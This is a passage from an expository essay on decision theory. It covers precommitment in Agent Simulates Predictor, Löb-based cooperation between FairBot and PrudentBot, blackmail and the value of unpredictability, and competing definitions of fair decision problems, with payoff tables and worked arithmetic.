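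An agent could also bind itself by rewriting its own program. *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* describes an agent that turns itself into whichever program it expects to do best. In one example, two copies of the agent, numbered 1 and 2, each get $10 if they choose different options. Both can become a program that returns A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. The post also claims that this agent solves ASP, but gives no details. Presumably the agent would have to turn itself into a one-boxer before calculating the prediction.

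Alex Mennen proposed an agent that can commit to an answer before it has finished thinking. The predictor simulates the agent up to the commitment and then proves that the agent will one-box whatever it calculates afterwards. Mennen had no proof that the agent would always commit correctly when the predictor's axioms are stronger than the agent's. The agent might take its own two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms are contradictory, and then it would see no reason to one-box.

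In discussion of the proposal, a reader described two variants of ASP that make it hard to commit before simulating the predictor:

- **The simulation is part of the answer.** The agent must write out a full simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes", and it gets nothing if the simulation is missing or wrong. Each possible answer is now a simulation followed by a choice. The agent can't prove that any of these answers pays more than zero until it has proved that the simulation in it is correct, and by then it knows the prediction.
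- **The simulation is a key.** The rules of the problem are encrypted, and the key is the simulation itself. The agent knows only that decrypting the message will reveal the rules, so it doesn't know that there are any boxes until it has simulated the predictor.

Mennen thought a modified agent could handle the first variant by dividing its answer into parts and choosing each part separately. It could commit to ending with "one box", then carry out the simulation and write it down. The agent would need a way to decide which divisions were worth considering. It would also have to trust itself to produce a correct simulation later, which is difficult for an agent that relies on proofs about its own behaviour. Mennen therefore suggested leaving the simulation to a simpler subroutine.

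The encrypted variant is harder, and at first Mennen had no good answer to it. One suggestion is that the agent could use the simulation to read the rules, then ignore the simulation when working out what the predictor will do. A predictor that trusted the agent to do this could simulate the agent on the decrypted problem alone. But the agent can't commit early to one-boxing without knowing the rules, so it would need a much more general commitment, to treat any prediction about itself as still open even after calculating that prediction.

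### The cost of deciding too soon

An agent that chooses its policy early has to rely on poor beliefs. A logical inductor is guaranteed to do well only in the long run, and its probabilities after a short run may be wildly wrong. Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it works only if the agent chooses its policy after its beliefs have become sensible and before it learns the information it would do better to ignore. He offers no principle for finding that moment.

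He illustrates the trade-off with counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $100 because a certain digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay in the odd case. Before the agent knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is odd, paying just loses $100.

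Demski's agent pays if the digit is too hard to calculate in the time allowed for choosing a policy. Shortening that time makes the agent pay for easier digits too, but it also makes the agent slower to reach sensible policies. A policy chosen before the agent could do simple arithmetic would cover nearly every case, but the agent would then be poorly equipped to choose one.

Sometimes an agent cannot precommit early enough. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only after predicting that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it knows that it exists, it will plant them. But if its starting information includes facts about itself or sensory data, it can infer that it exists before it has chosen anything.

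How accurate an agent's early beliefs need to be depends on how much it would lose from a mistaken commitment. Suppose the agent has misread its problem with probability *e*, and a verified commitment to one-box earns the agent $1,000,000 if it has read the problem correctly and nothing if it hasn't. Without the commitment, it gets $1,000 either way. It should commit if *e* is below 0.999, so even very poor beliefs are good enough. If a mistaken commitment would instead lose $1,000,000, the agent should commit only if *e* is below 0.4995.

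An agent can reduce the risk by committing to as little as possible. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* points out that an agent that decides early can choose to postpone the rest of the decision, while one that decides late can't go back and decide earlier. But the agent can use this option well only if its early beliefs are accurate enough to show how unreliable they are. *Open problem*, a post about the early beliefs such an agent would need, also requires them to capture the consequences of different policies and allow for what later calculations reveal.

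The agent might also learn from practice when to commit. It could spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller versions of the problem and notice that agents that decide early get more money. If it notices this too late for the predictor to see, its best option is probably to take both boxes.

### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

A predictor that defaults to predicting "two-box" rewards agents whose one-boxing it can verify. The same kind of default can let two players who predict each other cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's code.

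Howard and McAfee each devised a simple program of this kind in the 1980s. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit it, but it defects even against programs whose code differs from its own only in trivial details.

LaVictoire and colleagues propose a more flexible program, FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects by default otherwise. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

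When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with its code. Slepnev showed that the two copies cooperate:

1. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then FairBot cooperates, because that is what its code says to do.
2. PA can prove the statement in step 1 by examining the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
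4. Each copy finds this proof and cooperates.

The argument also works for two versions of FairBot written in different programming languages, and for versions that search only for proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score higher by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It searches for that proof in PA with an added axiom that PA is consistent. Without the axiom, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because PA alone can't prove that PA has no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

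The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, using the dollar amounts from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT programs.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $2 | $0 | $2 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $3 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| FairBot | $2 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | $3 | $1 | $2 | $2 |

If an opponent can gain by exploiting a commitment, the commitment has to be conditional as well as provable. CooperateBot's commitment is the easiest to verify, but PrudentBot defects against it because CooperateBot would cooperate whatever PrudentBot did. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gains nothing by leaving the box empty, so an unconditional commitment to one-box is safe once the predictor has verified it.

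LaVictoire and colleagues note that the game is analogous to Newcomb's problem, where Löb's theorem can also help an agent. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the agent one-boxes. The agent runs the predictor's whole search, then one-boxes if the box is full and takes both boxes if it is empty. The predictor will predict one-boxing, although this agent is a conformist and the rule therefore seems to allow either prediction. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, the box is full and the agent does one-box. PA can prove that conditional from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent one-boxes. The predictor finds the proof, and the agent gets $1,000,000 despite knowing the prediction before choosing.

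The conformist also does better than an unconditional one-boxer if the predictor's search is too short to find the proof, because it discovers that the box is empty and takes the $1,000. To gain this protection, it has to give up the extra $1,000 whenever it calculates that the box is full, which the usual agent in ASP fails to do.

### Blackmail and the value of being unpredictable

An agent who faces a possible threat may not want anyone to predict her response. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a blackmailer, Stormy, who has learned of Donald's indiscretion. If she threatens him and he refuses to pay, his secret comes out and she is revealed as a blackmailer, so both suffer. Once she has threatened him, Donald does better to pay. Stormy knows this, so she has a reason to make the threat.

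Suppose the secret's exposure would cost Donald $1,000,000 and Stormy demands $100,000. The table compares a cautious Stormy, who threatens Donald only if she predicts he will pay, with a reckless Stormy, who threatens him unless she predicts he will refuse.

| Donald | Cautious Stormy | Reckless Stormy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictably pays | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Predictably refuses | $0 | $0 |
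| Unpredictable, would pay | $0 | −$100,000 |
| Unpredictable, would refuse | $0 | −$1,000,000 |

If Stormy is cautious, she does nothing when she can't predict what Donald will do. A Donald who would pay therefore saves $100,000 by being unpredictable, and does as well as if he were sure to refuse. If Stormy is reckless, being unpredictable doesn't help him at all, and it is disastrous if he would refuse.

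A blackmailer who works with probabilities falls between the two. If Stormy gains $100,000 when Donald pays and loses $300,000 when he refuses, the threat is worthwhile only if she thinks he is more than 75% likely to pay. Donald is then safe if he would decide by tossing a fair coin. But if a refusal would cost her only $50,000, the threshold falls to one third, and the threat is worthwhile even if he would toss the coin.

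Schwarz says that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay, and that FDT is wrong to recommend refusal. The FDT agent reasons that a person who refuses is less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant to someone already being blackmailed, who can no longer avoid the threat. He assumes that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that the victim will never face a similar situation again.

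The size of the demand matters more to this dispute than Schwarz's example suggests. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers alike with probability *e*. A policy of refusing loses 1,000,000*e* dollars on average, while a policy of paying loses 1 − *e*. Refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million. Otherwise paying is better, even when the policy is chosen before any threat. With a demand of $100,000, the threshold rises to about one in eleven, so the two theories disagree over a much wider range of cases.

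Schwarz suggests that a CDT agent can get the same protection from different preferences. If Donald is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, refusing is his best option even after Stormy threatens him, so she has no reason to make the threat. In the example, his pride would have to be worth more than $900,000 to him, the difference between the cost of exposure and the payment. Like a contract with a penalty clause, his pride deters Stormy only if she knows about it.

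Refusing to pay can help even when it doesn't prevent a threat. In XOR blackmail, which Demski also considers, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster will occur, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000, and the letter demands $1,000. An agent who would refuse gets the letter only when there is a disaster, and loses $10,000 on average. An agent who would pay gets the letter only when there is no disaster, and loses $10,990 on average, because she suffers the same disasters and pays in the other 99% of cases. Demski's agent chooses not to pay. An EDT agent who has received the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there will be no disaster.

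Stormy can also commit. If she binds herself to threaten Donald whatever she predicts, and he learns this before he settles his own policy, his best response is to pay. If he binds himself to refuse before she settles hers, her best response is to leave him alone. Each therefore has a reason to commit before the other does, and to spend less time thinking first. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, he refuses, she carries out the threat, and both suffer.

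### When to be predictable

An agent should want to be predictable if the predictor's response to a correct prediction is better for her than its default response. This is true of a one-boxer when the predictor assumes two-boxing by default, but not of someone who would pay a cautious blackmailer.

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* proposes that an agent should make itself easy to predict when correlation with others helps it and hard to predict when correlation hurts it. His example of harmful correlation is matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. An opponent who can predict a player's choice wins every round. A player who tosses the coin wins half the rounds on average, even if the opponent knows she is tossing it, as long as nobody can foresee how it will land.

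An agent will find it harder to be predictable to a benefactor and unpredictable to a blackmailer if both use the same methods. If Newcomb's predictor can read her code, so can Stormy, the blackmailer. If she would pay Stormy, she has to either hide her reasoning, and perhaps lose the million, or change her policy. If she decides to refuse threats, she no longer needs to hide anything from Stormy, and she is safer against a reckless blackmailer if her refusal is easy to predict.

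## What makes a decision problem fair?

An agent's earnings in a problem are evidence about its decision theory only if the problem isn't rigged, and problems are easy to rig. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that tells an agent to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly in most problems, but a reliable predictor could reward agents who follow it and punish everyone else. Alphabetical agents would then earn more than CDT, EDT and FDT agents, but nobody would conclude that people should choose alphabetically. A similar problem can be constructed against any decision theory, so no theory does best in every problem.

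Causal decision theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem. They argue that the predictor rewards irrational agents, so the wealth of one-boxers no more supports one-boxing than the wealth of alphabetical agents supports choosing alphabetically. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why only the alphabet problem is unfair.

### Rewarding the choice or the reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent takes. She gets the million if she predictably one-boxes, whether she does so because she follows FDT or EDT or because "one-box" comes before "two-box" in the alphabet. In the alphabet problem, by contrast, the predictor would punish an FDT agent even if she chose the same option as an agent who chooses alphabetically. An agent can reasonably complain that she had no say in which decision procedure she has, but it is much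 stranger for her to say the same of her actions.

They also think the charge of rewarding irrationality begs the question. The charge explains the alphabetical agent's success well, because we already know from other problems that the alphabetical rule is bad. But the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This excludes a problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who *would* two-box in Newcomb's problem, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory (FDT) does worse than a rival. They hope that one theory can match or beat all others in fair problems, provided that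 someone can make the notion of fairness precise.

Arbital's *Fair problem class*, an encyclopedia entry on theories like FDT, defines a class of problems as fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that pays $10 for option X and nothing for option Y is fair. It would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents who chose X because of its place in the alphabet, and nothing to those who chose X because they wanted the money.

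### From acts to programs

Each definition of this kind requires that agents who are alike in a specified respect earn the same. The table lists four versions, from the strictest to the most permissive.

| What the payoff may depend on | Who must earn the same | A problem that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| The act alone | Agents who perform the same act | $10 for X, nothing for Y |
| The act and a prediction of it | Agents who perform the same act and receive the same prediction | Newcomb's problem |
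| The whole policy | Agents who would do the same in every situation | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes |
| The program | Only agents with the same program | The alphabet problem |

The last version excludes almost nothing, since nearly any problem treats identical programs alike. The disagreements are about the other three.

Newcomb's problem could also go in the top row. If the predictor never errs, every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000, so you can tell the payoff from the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, you can still tell the odds of each payoff from the act. A causal decision theorist can accept that payoffs correlate with acts but deny that the act causes the payoff, so in her view the problem still penalises agents for something they can't affect when they choose. The definition shows that Newcomb's predictor does not discriminate between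 styles of reasoning, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational.

The transparent version needs the third row. Under Drescher's rule, the one-boxer and the rebel both take only the large box, but the one-boxer finds $1,000,000 in it and the rebel finds nothing. They earn different amounts because of what the rebel would have done in a situation she never reaches. Someone who thinks payoffs should depend only on what an agent actually does will find this unfair, while someone who allows them to depend on policies will not.

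### Policies with probabilities in them

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards. In the standard model, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's act. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they may also depend directly on the agent's policy, meaning the probability that she chooses each act in each state. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car. If other drivers know that a type of car always drives carefully, they cut in front of it more often, so careful driving delays that car more than it would delay one that was only sometimes careful.

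Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem in this form with small payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent one-boxes. One-boxing pays 10 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability *p* and otherwise 5. For any given *p*, two-boxing is worth 5 more. But the expected value of the whole policy is

*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

which rises from 5 for an agent who always two-boxes to 10 for one who always one-boxes.

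In other problems of this class the best policy is to randomise. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent, who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Suppose she tosses a biased coin and stays with probability *p*. Death knows *p* but not how the coin will land, so he also chooses Damascus with probability *p*. They end up in different cities with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if she is certain to stay or flee and reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a Death who can foresee the result of any method of randomising that isn't truly random, so such methods don't help the agent against him. Both versions are fair by the policy definition, because Death responds only to what she will do or how likely she is to do it.

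A fair problem may have no best policy. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent is more likely to one-box than two-box. An agent who favours one-boxing can always do slightly better by lowering her probability of one-boxing towards 50%, but at exactly 50% the predictor leaves the box empty. Bell and colleagues show that a best policy always exists if rewards and transitions change with the policy without sudden jumps like this one. They expect many real cases to meet this condition, because a predictor that estimates an agent's probabilities from a sample of her behaviour will respond gradually as they change.

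Even when a best policy exists, an ordinary learning method may not find it. Bell and colleagues study agents that learn the expected reward of each act from experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest. If such an agent keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, every act in that policy must be best *given that policy*. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to always two-box, which has an expected value of 5, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. The fairness of the problem doesn't settle whether this result supports two-boxing, as a causal decision theorist might argue, or shows a fault in the learning method, as a functional decision theorist might.

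### Three classes for updateless decision theory

Slepnev has proposed three formal classes of fair problems for UDT. In an answer to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, he described them as basically equivalent.

The simplest class of fair problems consists of the one-player games that cousin_it posted. The tree for such a game can't record why the player makes a choice, so it can't represent the alphabet problem, which depends on that reason.

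Slepnev's next class consists of programs that can call a halting oracle. In this class, a problem is fair if the agent's formal system proves a payoff for every act. If some act has no provable payoff, the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is programmed to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". Requiring these proofs excludes some problems in which nobody rewards or punishes a style of reasoning. A commenter on the post counts the Prisoner's Dilemma as slightly unfair when the two players have different payoffs, because theorists don't know how to guarantee that the necessary proofs exist.

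The remaining class uses provability logic, a formal language with a symbol for "it is provable that". A decision problem in this language is a list of formulas, one for each possible outcome, with gaps for statements about what the agent does. Whatever goes into the gaps, exactly one of the formulas must be true. The problem is fair if the following holds for any two agents:

*If A and B perform the same act, then A and B get the same outcome.*

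A decision problem is fair if agents that act the same way get the same outcome, and *provably* fair if the logic can prove this. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor fills the box according to what the agent does, as it would if it ran her program, but not if it fills the box only when it finds a proof that she will one-box. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). Agent A always one-boxes, while agent B one-boxes if PA is consistent and otherwise two-boxes. Since PA is consistent, both one-box. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that B one-boxes, and the predictor gives the million only to A.

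All three classes are idealised. Slepnev said he had not managed to define any class of fair problems for ordinary programs without an oracle, which are the only agents anyone could actually build.

### When the predictor simulates someone else

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a post on LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that a single theory could do best in every problem whose payoffs don't depend on the agent's reasoning. TDT (timeless decision theory) is an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that shares FDT's central idea, and FDT agents would make the same choices in these problems.

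The post first sets aside a plainly unfair case, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who follows TDT. In the case that causes trouble, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem before the actual agent arrives, and never examines the actual agent. Omega fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes and leaves it empty if the simulated agent two-boxes. It then explains the setup to whoever is in the room.

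A TDT agent knows that the simulated agent will reason exactly as she does. If they both two-box, she gets $1,000, and if they both one-box, she gets $1,000,000, so she one-boxes. Any other agent can infer from this that the opaque box is full and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The visible $1,000 could be replaced with any amount up to $1,000,000, so another agent can earn up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

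The problem looks fair by the definitions above. The box has the same contents for every visitor, and anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. The payoff depends only on the act, so the problem meets the strictest condition in the table.

Randomising doesn't help a TDT agent here. If she one-boxes with probability *s*, so does the simulated agent, and the box is full with probability *s* for every visitor. A rival who always takes both boxes therefore averages $1,000 × *s* more than she does. She could match the rival only by setting *s* to zero, and then both would get $1,000.

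Some commenters on the post denied that the agents face the same problem, since every agent except the TDT agent knows that she isn't the simulated one. The TDT agent lacks this information because of the theory she follows, not because of anything she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related suggestion about another problem of this kind, proposing to compare each theory on the version of the problem aimed at that theory. The next table applies their suggestion to this case.

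| Omega simulates | A TDT agent earns | A CDT agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| A TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The TDT agent never does better than the CDT agent within either row. But if each agent faces a simulation of her own theory, the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,000, because each is then effectively facing the original Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, and a matching problem may not always exist.

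An agent might also avoid the problem by differing slightly from the simulated one. Suppose two TDT programs are identical except for a comment in the code, which reads "Alice" in one and "Bob" in the other. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob knows it is not the simulated program and can safely take both boxes. Alice still can't, and Omega can construct a similar problem for Bob. If Omega reveals only that it simulated some TDT program, Bob might be that program, so it has to one-box too. Programs that always treated such small differences as important might also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although one commenter argued that Alice and Bob could still cooperate there because their situations mirror each other.

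A variant from the same discussion treats both theories alike. Omega tosses a coin, simulates a CDT agent if it lands heads and a TDT agent if it lands tails, and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The table gives an agent's average payoff, which depends on her own choice and on the choice of agents who follow the other theory.

| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
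|---|---|---|
| Her theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Her theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Although Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory, the TDT agent averages $500,000 by one-boxing, while the CDT agent averages $501,000 by two-boxing. Yet each agent is $499,000 better off if her theory recommends one-boxing. The CDT agent would have averaged $1,000,000 if her theory had recommended it, and the TDT agent would have averaged only $1,000 if hers had not.

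The TDT agent earns less in the coin problem than a different agent would have earned in her place, but she would not have earned more by choosing differently. A commenter suggested calling a problem unfair if an agent can win as much as it possibly can and still win less than some other possible agent would. By that definition the coin problem is unfair to TDT, although nobody in it discriminates against TDT.

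### Penalties for agreeing with a theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* also describes a game in which the agent must take exactly one of ten closed boxes. Omega has simulated a TDT agent to work out how likely she is to take each box. It puts $1,000,000 in the box she is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. A TDT agent who always took the same box would never find the money. Her best strategy is to choose each box with a probability of 10%, because the least likely box can't have a higher probability than that. Omega then puts the money in box 1, and she wins $100,000 on average. Every other agent can work this out and take box 1 for $1,000,000.

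The rivals' advantage depends on how Omega breaks ties. If Omega broke them at random, nobody could tell which of the ten boxes held the money, and everyone would average $100,000.

In a simpler problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. An FDT agent who doesn't randomise is always punished, while agents who follow other theories may escape. Here randomising removes the disadvantage completely, as long as the agent and the copy use independent coins. With two options and fair coins, the FDT agent is punished half the time, and so are agents who follow any other theory, because nobody can foresee what the copy will do.

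A harder version penalises matching *probabilities*. Omega runs the agent many times to measure how often she takes each option, does the same with a stored program that follows a particular theory, and penalises her if the results are close. An agent who follows that theory will match the stored program whatever probabilities the theory recommends. She can escape only if she has some random information that the stored program lacks, such as a password she received before Omega copied her. Her copies all have the password, so she can use it to pick one set of probabilities for all of them, and the stored program probably won't pick the same set. The password makes her unpredictable to the stored program, but Omega can still predict her by running her copies, so she can go on one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

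### "Evil" problems in provability logic

Someone might suspect that these cases exploit some vagueness about what it means to simulate a theory. A version in provability logic removes that doubt. For any decision theory *T* that the logic can express, and any choice between two acts, it works as follows:

1. The problem determines which act *T* would choose in this very problem. A theorem about self-reference guarantees that the question has an answer.
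2. An agent who chooses the same act as *T* gets the second-best outcome.
3. An agent who chooses the other act gets the best outcome.

Researchers call such problems "evil", but each one satisfies the definition of provable fairness, because agents who perform the same act always get the same outcome. *T* gets only the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always returns the other act gets the best. So no theory that the logic can express does best in every fair problem. The diagonalising agent uses the same method against her predictor, except that here the problem contradicts the agent. The programs in this setting have no access to random numbers, so they can't avoid this result by randomising.

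UDT can still do well in a weaker sense. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* builds on a theorem about a version of UDT that searches for proofs in PA. By that theorem, for any provably fair problem, there is a true statement that would lead this version of UDT to the best outcome if added to PA as an axiom. This is because a fair problem assigns one outcome to each act, so the axiom can list each act's outcome, and the agent then picks the best. The post also proves the stronger result that UDT does at least as well as any given rival in a fair problem if its proof system can prove which act the rival chooses and what the rival gets.

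These theorems don't contradict the result about evil problems. UDT with an extra axiom is a different program from UDT without it, so it can win the evil problem aimed at the original, but another evil problem targets the new program. We can think of an evil problem as containing a mathematical question slightly too hard for its target. A rival who can answer the question wins because she knows more, and the target would do equally well if someone told it the answer. On this reading, evil problems reveal more about the limits of self-knowledge than about which theory is correct. They also show that Yudkowsky and Soares need more than an exact definition of fairness. If "fair" means only that payoffs ignore how an agent reaches her choice, no theory can match or beat every rival in all fair problems.

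### Does fairness need a definition?

In the discussion of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Wei Dai questioned the point of defining a class of fair problems. If a theory could handle a problem well without doing worse elsewhere, he could think of no reason to exclude that problem except to justify not solving it. He preferred to look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs among the problems people and machines will really face.

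The response to *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives this objection some force. *Problematic Problems for TDT* reported that the best suggestion so far was to adjust the definition of fairness so that the new problems would count as unfair. If we change the definition whenever a favoured theory fails, we can't use it as evidence for that theory.

Chris Leong, who had started the discussion, replied that one class of fair problems led to CDT and another to TDT. On his view, defining such classes is theoretical work, separate from designing practical methods for coping with unfairness, and both produce insights. The classes do roughly match the theories, since CDT suits problems in which only the act matters, TDT also handles those in which predictions of the act matter, and UDT also handles those in which the whole policy matters. The claim that such classes led to the theories is more convincing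 for the later theories than for CDT, whose defenders argue from what an act can cause rather than from a list of fair problems. But the theorems about UDT in provability logic do depend on an exactly defined class of problems.

Leong also suspected that any theory that did well in problems outside the usual classes would do badly in others. Dai answered that a combined theory could do well in both by first working out what kind of problem it faces and then applying the method that suits that kind. His argument works if the agent can recognise the problem and change methods before the predictor's forecast depends on the old method. Even then, the combined theory can't always do best, because it is itself a program, and someone can construct an evil problem for it.

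An agent should do as well as she can even in an unfair problem. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which every CDT agent receives an extra billion dollars for turning up. A TDT agent can't match that, but she should still one-box and leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Calling the problem unfair means only that the extra billion shouldn't count as evidence for CDT.

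The same post discusses how likely agents are to face its problems outside a thought experiment. Such problems may not be very far-fetched. A predictor that lacks the resources to simulate every visitor might simulate one typical agent and use the result to decide whether to fill the box for everyone. If the typical agent follows FDT, the box will be full, and any visitor who can show that the simulation didn't depend on her own choice can take the extra $1,000.

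## Is it fair to penalise an agent for being hard to predict?

In 2019 Chris Leong asked whether the usual argument that Newcomb's problem is fair also applies to Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP). Yudkowsky and Soares call Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent chooses, however she arrives at her choice. Leong pointed out that how she arrives at it also matters in ASP, because the predictor can foresee her choice only if her algorithm is simple enough.

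The complaint is easiest to state for the limited predictor problem. Suppose the predictor simulates each agent for a million steps and assumes two-boxing if it has no answer by then. A program called Quick returns "one-box" at step 10, and a program called Slow returns "one-box" at step two million. The case against the problem is a short argument:

1. In a fair problem, agents who would make the same choice in every situation earn the same.
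2. Quick and Slow would both one-box in every situation.
3. Quick gets $1,000,000 and Slow gets nothing.
4. So the limited predictor problem is not fair.

Changing the default doesn't rescue the problem, as we can see by adding a quick and a slow two-boxer.

| | Default "two-box" | Default "one-box" |
|---|---|---|
| Quick one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Slow one-boxer | $0 | $1,000,000 |
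| Quick two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Slow two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Under the default "one-box", the two one-boxers earn the same, but the slow two-boxer earns $1,000,000 more than the quick one. If the predictor guesses instead, the quick and slow agents in both pairs earn different amounts on average. Anyone who thinks the problem is fair therefore has to reject one of the first two premises.

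### Running time as behaviour

The second premise is the obvious one to reject. A student who writes the right answer after the exam ends has not done the same thing as one who finishes in time, and few people think deadlines are unfair. If the time an agent takes to answer is part of its behaviour, then Quick and Slow behave differently, and the predictor can fairly treat them differently.

Decision theorists rarely describe behaviour this way because the agents in their models seldom need time to think. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can perform every relevant computation.

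In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong (2019) imagines a program whose reward depends only on whether it outputs A or B and whether its run is short or long. He counts the problem as fair, at least to a first approximation, if some program can work out the four rewards and choose both its answer and its running time.

This makes fairness a matter of degree. Suppose a program needs 5,000 steps to read the limited predictor problem and work out that it should one-box quickly. With a time limit of a million steps, it has 995,000 left to check its work. With a limit of 6,000, it has 1,000 left, and with a limit of 1,000, only programs that one-box without reading the problem can win. Leong notes that a shortage of time does no harm when a slow answer earns the best reward.

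But if running time counts as behaviour, memory use and comments in the code could count too. If every fact about a program counted, no two different programs would behave alike, and even the problem that rewards alphabetical agents would be fair.

One possible limit is to count only what an outsider could record without opening the program, such as its running time but not a comment in its code. Leong's example suggests a different limit: count only what a program can adjust once it has read the problem. Running time still counts under this limit, but the alphabet problem is less clear. A program could choose alphabetically on this one occasion and win if the predictor rewarded that, but not if the predictor rewarded only programs that had always chosen alphabetically.

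The two limits give different answers for ASP. The predictor in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. Two programs could both return "one-box" at step two million. One spends the time counting. The other does a long calculation, then one-boxes if the result is even and two-boxes if it is odd. The result is even. The predictor can prove in a few lines what the counting program will do, but a proof about the calculating program may be too long for it to find. If it is, the counting program gets $1,000,000 and the calculating program gets nothing.

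An outside observer who timed these programs could not tell them apart, so ASP is unfair if only recordable facts count. It may still be fair by the other standard, because a program that read the problem in time could decide not to make its answer depend on a long calculation. The defence based on running time therefore works well for the limited predictor problem, but it covers ASP only if being easy to predict is something an agent does.

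Vanessa Kosoy describes an agent for which the penalty is fair. In the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she considers an agent that plays many rounds against a predictor that knows its code and sees its memory at the start of each round. The predictor simulates the agent successfully unless the agent runs a program that requires too much computation for the predictor to run it too. In that case, the predictor may fall back on the pessimistic default. If the agent allows for the possibility that running a program has side effects, as other actions do, it can learn from experience that the box is full whenever it one-boxes without running such a program. Kosoy expects the agent to settle on this policy.

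### A long series of the same problem

Jessica Taylor gave a different defence of ASP's fairness in reply to Leong's question. She imagined a long series of ASP problems in which both sides know what happened in every earlier round. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it learns from experience. If the agent keeps to some policy, the predictor will eventually learn it whatever the agent's source code looks like, and from then on only the policy matters.

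A much cruder learner is enough to show the effect. Suppose the agent has one-boxed in *c* of the first *k* rounds, and the predictor assigns probability (*c* + 1)/(*k* + 2) to one-boxing in the next round and puts that fraction of $1,000,000 in the opaque box.

| Round | Agent that always one-boxes | Agent that always two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 2 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
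| 10 | $909,091 | $91,909 |
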